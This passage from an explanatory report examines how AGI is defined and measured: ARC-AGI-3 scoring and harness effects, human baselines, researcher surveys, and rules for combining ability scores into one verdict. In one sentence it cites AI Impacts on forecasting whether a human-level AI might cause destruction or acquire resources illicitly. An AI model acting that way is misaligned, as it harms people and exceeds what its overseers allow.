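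An AI scores 100 percent if it matches the human baseline for the number of moves. The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's result, but ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing its consequences, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. One lucky run could set a baseline that even a perfect reasoner would often miss. ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100 to 115 percent, so that excellent results on other levels could make up for one weak level.

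Both changes made a perfect score easier to reach, though scores rose by only about half a percentage point at the time, for people and AI alike. The new baseline is still more demanding than "median human" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games was still only 7.78 percent in July 2026. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for the new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference between these two scores came from the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can use.

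ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. In it, the model keeps only the notes it writes down from one move to the next. OpenAI's own harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the context window. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
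|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. Switching from the standard harness to OpenAI's raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at one setting and from 54.8 to 99.9 percent at the other. In OpenAI's harness, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score. This suggests that Astra could work out the games and that its main difficulty in the standard harness was retaining what it had worked out.

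Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role. The harness explains the gap between the two scores, but it contains no knowledge of the games. People don't lose their train of thought after every move in a game, so OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the conditions the human players had. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

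Other harnesses give the model substantial help. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent with this harness and 13.33 percent without it. The team had the model replay games it did poorly on, with more reasoning, and kept the better score. People who study the public games can also build strategies for them into a harness, and then part of the score reflects the designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore excludes results on the public games from the official ranking. In an earlier experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

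At maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. Astra worked out compact rules for each game and recorded them in its own shorthand, which let it plan many moves ahead.

But moves are only one way to measure efficiency. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, so Astra's efficiency on the new games would be less impressive if OpenAI had trained it on many similar ones. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by making the private games differ from the public ones, but outsiders cannot check what a company used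 for training.

Later results make ARC-AGI-3 less likely to reveal a gap again. Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in OpenAI's harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard using a freely available model, a single graphics card and no internet access.

### Whether ARC Prize's position is consistent

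ARC Prize treats its tests as able to rule out AGI but not to prove it. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, it wrote that AGI will have arrived "when this gap is zero". The gap covers every task anyone can find that is easy for people and hard for AI. Each benchmark samples only a small part of it, so an AI could match people on one benchmark and still not be AGI.

The foundation's wording has mostly respected this distinction. When ARC Prize released the human data, while AI was still failing the games, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After Astra, the dataset could no longer support that claim. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize wrote only that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". This weaker statement is the right one, because ARC Prize had just lost its best evidence of a gap.

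Astra's 62.7 percent in the standard harness shows that it falls short of the combined panel, and perhaps that it is bad at taking notes, but not that it is worse at these games than an ordinary player. If an AGI should be able to master the games in that harness, as ARC Prize believes, then the score looks like a remaining gap, which would rule out AGI under the foundation's own rule. But a deficit has to be relative to people, and a typical person, who finished fewer than half of even the easier public games, would also score well below 100 percent.

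ARC Prize's plans for its next test could cause a more serious inconsistency. In September it was considering how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Ordinary people invent things, such as new games for their children, so a test of innovation could still be easy for people and hard for AI. But hardly anyone can improve an AI system's design. If Astra couldn't either, that would not be evidence of a gap between it and ordinary people, and a test of this skill would break the rule that has defined the series since 2019.

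There is also some tension between the foundation's two definitions of AGI, one based on learning efficiency and the other on the absence of gaps. If AI companies trained on thousands of imitations of each new test, they could close one gap after another without building anything that learns as efficiently as a person. If no gaps remained, the result would seem to be AGI by the second definition but not by the first.

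But such a system would fail the next test if that test were really new, and the search for gaps could end only if the AI handled new tasks as well as people do on first contact. That would take much of the learning ability that the other definition requires. The two definitions therefore support each other as long as testers can keep inventing tasks unlike anything in the training data. Inventing such tasks is getting harder. AI took five years to beat the first ARC-AGI test and little more than five months to beat the third. When ARC Prize reported Astra's results, it noted that its games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world, but it did not name a task that ordinary people find easy and Astra cannot do.

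## Human-level as the target: which humans, and under what conditions

An AI that finished 60 percent of the ARC-AGI-3 games would do worse than ARC Prize's combined panel but better than a typical player. "Human-level" therefore means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Definitions of human-level AI differ mostly in their baselines, and several don't fully specify one.

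### What a baseline has to specify

A median adult, a median accountant and the world's best accountant would set three very different standards for auditing. The range of tasks also matters, since it could include physical work like roofing or only what people can do at a desk. Time and tools matter too, because an accountant with a week and the usual software will do better than the same accountant with an hour and a pencil.

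Cost is easier to overlook. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asked whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it has to be as cheap as a person. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people use "human-level" for both and then imagine both arriving at the same time. An AI that matches people at any cost could plausibly come years before one that matches them at human cost, and would probably have a much smaller effect on the economy.

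According to AI Impacts, the version in which AI matches people for what human labor would cost is the relevant one for predicting whether AI will replace workers or make the economy grow very fast. The version in which AI matches people at any cost is relevant to predicting how the public will react to human-level AI, or whether such an AI might cause destruction or acquire resources illicitly.

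An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose System W is scored out of 100 on each of four kinds of desk work, and counts as human-level if it equals or beats the baseline on all four.

| | Drafting a contract | Diagnosing from records | Auditing accounts | Translating Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System W | 78 | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| Median adult | 20 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Median professional in each field | 70 | 80 | 72 | 85 |
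| Best specialist in each field | 97 | 95 | 98 | 94 |
| World's best contract lawyer | 97 | 18 | 35 | 2 |

W passes easily against the median adult and narrowly against the median professionals. It fails against the best specialists, even though it translates Finnish better than any human. The bottom row shows that the world's best contract lawyer would fail against the median professionals too, because that baseline combines the skills of a lawyer, a doctor, an auditor and a translator, which hardly any individual could match.

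Whether a system counts as human-level also depends on the test conditions, even when the comparison group stays the same. Suppose these scores come from tasks with a one-hour limit. If the median lawyer would score 84 with a whole day, and W gains nothing from extra time, then W is no longer human-level by the professional standard when both get a day. Similarly, if W costs $900 per contract and a lawyer charges $400, W is human-level only if the definition allows it to cost more than a human.

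### Jobs as the measure

In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Programs would pass if they could "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. This makes the baseline for each job fairly low, because a machine only has to work well enough that an employer would keep it on, even if it doesn't outperform anyone.

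The range of jobs makes the employment test hard. The sample jobs in a set of lecture slides by Nilsson include meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Even a program that was an excellent financial examiner would need a capable robot body to work as a roofer's helper. MIRI considered the employment test even more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university degree.

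OpenAI's 2018 charter also uses work as the measure, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers a smaller share of work than Nilsson's test but requires a higher standard, since the AI has to do better than people. The charter doesn't specify which people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of AGI, matched OpenAI's definition to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But "outperform humans" could just as reasonably mean doing better than the average worker.

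It is also unclear whether the charter includes physical work. Building houses and picking fruit are economically valuable, but Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it had not meant to include such work. They also objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that an AI could be capable of valuable work it never does because the law forbids it or customers dislike it. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

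The economic value of work can also shift as AI improves. If machines translated documents for almost nothing, the price of translation would collapse, and the work that people still did better would make up a larger share of total value. An AI could then take over one kind of work after another without ever doing "most" economically valuable work. Measuring value at the prices of a fixed year would prevent this.

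A more basic problem with using jobs is that machines often don't do a job the way a person did. Davis points out that new technology frequently transforms the whole process, so comparing a machine's abilities with a worker's may not predict how useful the machine will be. A self-service till, for example, replaces a cashier by having customers scan their own shopping.

AI Impacts described a similar difficulty with an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. If this AI isn't human-level, AI could put everybody out of work without reaching human level. If the hairdressing AI is human-level, the standard seems to be whatever buyers prefer, and many ordinary machines already meet that. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, even though nobody would call the microscope human-level.

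### What the surveys of researchers ask

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The definition covers cost, but it doesn't specify whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones.

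The surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this should be nearly the same event as machines becoming able to do every task, since an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. But the researchers surveyed forecast very different dates for the two. The table gives the year by which they put the chance of each at 50 percent.

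| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but it may be the order of the questions. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. This may have reminded them of hard cases that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

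Even the format of the question affected the answers. In 2023, respondents asked when HLMI would reach a 50 percent chance put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

Changes in wording that should matter can also have little visible effect on forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that defined the goal as machines that can accomplish "every or almost every task" humans can currently do. This sounds easier than every task, but the researchers surveyed still gave a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different people, but many of them seem to have been forecasting very advanced AI in general and paying little attention to the exact definition.

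Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups they checked had responded at similar rates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes its forecasters as junior AI professionals. They expected HLMI much sooner, half of them by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040.

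The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the most carefully specified baseline in a recent survey. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3, which scored 99.9 percent, would have exceeded this cost limit, since it cost about 19 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human players.

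The institute also fixed the professionals' performance at its 2025 level. Otherwise the standard would rise as people used better AI tools, and an AI might have to beat professionals who were using that same AI.

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's predicted date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, predicted 2047. However, a footnote in the same report gives a stricter version of the definition, which requires beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks instead of the 90th percentile.

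These dates may already be too late. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. AI Impacts' newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A narrower target can produce a much earlier date even with a higher human standard. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would prefer having only automated researchers to having a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This baseline uses the best specialists in one occupation, while the Forecasting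 Research Institute's covers all mainly non-physical occupations. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI is improving, so their definitions explain only part of the difference between 2027 and 2050.

### Percentiles and time limits

All the definitions so far set a single threshold. Morris and colleagues, including Shane Legg, instead proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. They compared it to the standard levels for self-driving cars, which let people discuss progress without arguing about whether a car is truly autonomous. On their scale, a general AI handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level depends on how well it does most of them.

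| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group for each task includes only adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids giving an AI credit for beating people at something they never learned, such as reading Finnish, but it also means that the comparison group changes from task to task, as it did for System W. Almost no individual would qualify as a Competent AGI if the tasks included law, medicine and accounting, but a large share of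 adults would if the tasks were mostly things that everyone learns, such as following a story or planning a trip.

Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, so it isn't clear which of these they intended. They wrote that the required share of tasks would probably be very high but below 100 percent, because individual people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are also uneven.

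The skilled baseline is hard to apply consistently. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But under their own rule, an Expert system must do better than at least 90 percent of people who can draw.

They also considered which tools the humans should have, and preferred to decide this task by task. They argued that to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one should compare it with people driving modern cars that have driver-assistance systems, because those are the drivers it would replace. The same reasoning applies to office work, where a professional without a search engine would be an unrealistic comparison.

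In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-second AGI would need to beat them at answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures and judging whether sentences are grammatical. As t increases, the experts can plan, look things up and correct their mistakes, which raises the standard for the AI. A one-hour AGI could be better than most doctors at anything they can do in an hour and still be unable to run a clinical trial that takes them two years.

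Ngo's approach fits a common pattern in AI progress, in which systems have often mastered short tasks before long ones. METR measures something similar for software by estimating how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before an AI's success rate drops below a chosen level. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours. This doesn't make Mythos a three-hour AGI, because METR's tasks cover only software and a success rate doesn't show whether the model beat most experts.

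The following table compares what each definition specifies.

| Definition | People | Tasks | Time and tools | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Acceptable workers | Jobs people do, including physical ones | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | "Human workers" | Every task | Machines work unaided | Lower than human cost |
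| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 | 90 percent of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Not stated | Up to five times human cost |
| Competent AGI | Median skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | Tools depend on the task | Not stated |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Most experts | Most cognitive tasks | Time t for the experts | Not stated |

### Ordinary people or specialists

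Some definitions of AGI are so demanding that almost no human would meet them. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if human-level intelligence means being the best at everything, no human has it. That standard compares one AI with all of humanity working in perfect coordination. In the comments, a physics graduate from a leading university doubted that they would pass the test used in a well-known forecasting question about human-machine parity.

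Critics of these definitions say that they implicitly require genius. If an AI must be able to do anything "a human" can do, and "a human" means any human, it has to match Einstein at physics and the best living novelist at writing fiction, even though the phrase suggests ordinary ability. People can then describe AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because AI falls short of a standard that almost nobody meets. These critics would count an AI as AGI if it had the abilities of an average person, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed the best.

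In 2023, Legg defined AGI as AI that outperforms a typical person on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do", and thought it was not far off. He added that if people now wanted a bar that most humans wouldn't pass, this only showed how much progress AI had made.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Legg was the one moving the goalposts, in a way that "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7". People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator for being better than the average human, because they expect it to be right every time. Marcus wanted AGI to do what people ask of it, recognize what it cannot do and decline those requests. About a year and a half earlier, he had proposed five tests for AGI, which by his account people in the field found reasonable. Ordinary people could pass three, including understanding a film, but not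 the other two, which were writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and converting written mathematical proofs into symbolic form.

The calculator comparison is weaker than it seems, because people judge calculators by whether the answer is right, not by how they compare with humans. Buyers can sensibly want that reliability, but no human has it, so an AI could lack it and still be human-level. Marcus's better examples were things that ordinary people did well and the AI of 2023 did badly, such as summarising a text without making things up. These were deficits even by Legg's standard. Some of his examples are now out of date. Marcus said that language models couldn't stick to the explicit rules of games like chess, but by September 2026 Astra was working out the rules of unfamiliar games by itself.

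Legg's definition includes only tasks that people can typically do, which excludes surgery and tax law, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to replace a surgeon or tax lawyer. The Levels of AGI paper, which Legg co-wrote in the same year, instead uses skilled adults as the standard for every level above Emerging. The two standards are very different for playing the violin, but almost the same for a task like following a conversation, since nearly everyone has that skill.

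The main reason for choosing a higher bar than the typical adult is that an AI's usefulness at a job depends on how it compares with the people who do that job. An employer who needs an audit hires an accountant, so an AI that audits better than a random person may still be no use. People with uncommon abilities also do much of the work that made AGI seem important, such as scientific discovery. Defenders of demanding definitions add that most earlier writing about the dangers of AGI assumed a system with those abilities, so using the same word for something weaker would confuse readers.

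But this argument supports using professionals as the baseline, and only sometimes the best specialists. Most companies run on the work of ordinary accountants and programmers, so an AI at their level could already replace a lot of labour. The best specialists are the right comparison for questions such as whether an AI company would still want human researchers, which Lifland and colleagues ask. The typical adult is a better comparison for judging whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence that people have, because typical adults have it without being experts in anything.

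An untrained adult is an awkward baseline for tasks that people have to learn. Most adults in the world don't know how to play chess, so an AI could beat the median adult just by making legal moves. One suggestion is to use the median person after a month of training in the task. This would test what ordinary people can learn to do, but it would be expensive, because someone would have to train a group of people for every task.

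### Whether to say "human-level AI"

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it sounds vaguer. Experts use "AGI" in very different ways, but it sounds like a technical term with a settled meaning, so people may not notice when they mean different things by it. "Human-level AI" makes people ask "human-level at what?", how anyone is measuring it, and whether it is a meaningful bar. Toner calls this "a feature, not a bug", as long as people don't use these questions to deny that AI is becoming more capable.

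Toner is right that these are the questions to ask, but people don't always ask them. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one commenter had always assumed that "human-level" meant the average person, while another assumed it meant anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile. The surveys also leave the baseline open, since their definition of HLMI mentions only "human workers". Thousands of researchers gave dates for HLMI, and nobody can now tell which workers each of them had in mind.

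"Human-level intelligence" can also mislead in ways that "AGI" does not. It suggests that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, and that something important happens when AI passes human level. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* objects to both ideas. A pocket calculator far outperforms people at one thing, and an AI could be dangerous without being a good composer or art historian. One commenter noted that becoming smarter than half of humanity isn't obviously a bigger step than passing an IQ of 95 or 107. The post also raises the concern that people will take "human-level" to mean "conscious", because they assume that consciousness is what all human minds share.

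Others object that "human-level" makes people expect a system that resembles a human. Grace wrote that it suggests an AI competing with people on an even footing, when an AI with every human skill would probably be far better than people at many of them. Some writers would therefore just say "AGI", but the comparison with humans would remain, though less obviously, if they still defined AGI as matching people on every cognitive task.

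On balance, Toner's proposal is an improvement wherever the standard really is human performance, because it at least makes clear what kind of standard it is. It works best if the speaker also specifies which humans, and under what conditions. The title of Grace's article, "At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI", is precise but clumsy, and it still doesn't specify which humans. It is usually easier to write a full sentence, such as "The AI audits small companies as well as the median accountant with a day to do it, at twice the price".

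## From many abilities to one verdict

The claim that an AI is AGI covers many abilities, not just one task such as auditing small companies. Most systems do well at some abilities and badly at others, so anyone who makes the claim needs an aggregation rule, which turns the separate scores into one verdict.

Judging whether an AI has any deficits amounts to taking its minimum score, because the verdict depends only on the ability where it compares worst with people. Most published scores are averages, as Fourati points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), and an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If an AI scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its average is 90 and its minimum is 0. The Levels of AGI scale uses a third rule, under which a system only has to reach the standard on most tasks.

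### Ten domains with ten points each

In October 2025, 33 researchers published a detailed scoring system that uses an average. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, and Marcus, who had accused Legg of setting the bar too low.

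They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three levels. The lowest contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which face goes with which name. The middle level groups these into about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and the top level is general intelligence, the g factor.

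Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they left out six physical or sensory domains. They did this to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
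| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra, geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a few made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
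| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task with examples but let evaluators use the best test available at the time, so two evaluators could reasonably give the same model different scores. They also advise rephrasing questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

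GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it could not keep learning from new experiences after its training. Developers can partly hide this by feeding a long record of earlier work back into the model each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give no credit for it. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

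GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a newer model. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 scores. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues cover. Astra would probably gain points for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes the kind of puzzle ARC Prize uses. The score of 57 is therefore weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, but the domain scores are still useful for comparing aggregation rules.

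### From the average to the minimum

One formula covers both the average and the minimum. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the power mean is:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, which is zero if any score is zero.

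As p goes towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest score. For scores of 100 and 50 with p = −10, 50⁻¹⁰ is 1,024 times as large as 100⁻¹⁰, so the lower score almost completely determines the sum, and the power mean is about 54. At p = −100, it is about 50.3.

GPT-5's domain scores, in percent, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57 and their minimum is 0. The last column of the next table shows the results GPT-5 would have if it scored 30 percent for memory storage and nothing else changed, a case Fourati also considers.

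| Rule | p | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 percent for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 57 | 60 |
| Halfway to the geometric mean | 0.5 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 30 |

A modest memory would add only 3 points to GPT-5's average but 54 points to its geometric mean. Fourati thinks the stricter rules are closer to what "general" means, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting storage. But the strictest rules hide progress, since the minimum doesn't change until the weakest ability improves. As a compromise, Fourati averages M_p over p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

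These numbers depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. But nothing about GPT-5 justifies choosing a millionth. Replacing zeros with 1 percent of the full score would give a geometric mean of about 39, and replacing them with a trillionth would give about 4.

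Many of the zeros also don't mean that GPT-5 lacked the ability altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues scored its visual reasoning at 0 out of 2, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 70.8 percent on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, against a human average of 88.9 percent. Rounding down to zero lowers GPT-5's score by at most two points in an ordinary average, but in a geometric mean the zero counts as a total absence of the ability.

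Fourati supports the score of 24 by noting that it is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while the average of 57 is much higher. This is weak evidence because the two percentages need not match. Chen's prizewinning system later scored 91.25 percent on such puzzles, which does not mean it has 91 percent of general intelligence.

Scores under the strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues split their ten domains into 47 smaller parts, and GPT-5 scored zero on 18 of them. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 percent to 19 percent, or to 5 percent if every part counted equally. In that domain, GPT-5 had full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, but zero for adapting to unstated rules.

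If the score were the minimum over all 47 parts, an AI that was perfect except for having no ear for music would score zero, and so would a tone-deaf professor. An average is much less sensitive to how the domains are divided into parts, as long as the total weight of each domain stays the same.

### Changing the weights

Another response is to keep the average but give important abilities more weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that memory storage and speed should not count equally, because a slow system can still learn from experience but one that retains nothing cannot. Reynolds suggests weights that partly reflect how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14 percent and speed 6 percent.

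But these weights make Reynolds's own problem slightly worse. Memory storage now counts for only 7 percent, down from 10, so an AI with no lasting memory could score 93. GPT-5's score also rises from 57 to about 64, because the weights favour reading, mathematics and knowledge. No set of weights can fully solve this, because an AI that gets zero on one ability can still score 100 minus that ability's weight.

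Reynolds's second proposal does more to address the problem. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on reasoning problems but only 30 percent on similar ones a day later. A single test would miss this, so Reynolds wants evaluators to test models repeatedly. They would check whether the pattern of strengths stays the same when conditions change, whether a model retains what it has been taught, and whether it makes fewer mistakes when it gets several attempts. Reynolds would report these results separately instead of adding them to the total.

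Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They call equal weights one of many reasonable choices, and they warn that an AI with a total score of 90 and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia". They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

Their definition of AGI is also stricter than an average suggests. An AI can earn at most 10 points in each domain, so mathematical ability beyond full marks can't make up for poor hearing. To score 100, it must get full marks in every domain. The average and the minimum are therefore the same at 100, and the choice between them only affects how people describe systems that fall short.

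The difference returns when the threshold is lower. Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 percent by the end of 2030. A model could pass that threshold with just over half the marks for memory storage.

The average is better for tracking progress, since it rises whenever any ability improves. The minimum is better for deciding whether an AI could take over everything a person does, because one missing ability might prevent that. But the minimum is a less convincing test of general intelligence. People with severe amnesia cannot form new lasting memories, but they can still reason and hold a conversation, and few people would say they have lost their general intelligence.

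### A profile without a total

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, have proposed doing without a total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
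- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier tests of AGI lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the AI and a large sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools. The sample would be representative of the population, except that everyone in it would have finished secondary school or the equivalent. For each faculty, evaluators would calculate what percentage of these people the AI outperforms. The tasks would stay private so that companies could not train on them, and a third party would check the results.

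Burnell and colleagues in effect apply the minimum rule to percentiles instead of test scores. They would say that an AI had significant weaknesses if it scored below the human median on even one faculty. They also state that an AI that lags behind people in one or more faculties clearly cannot match "the generality of human intelligence". An AI above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

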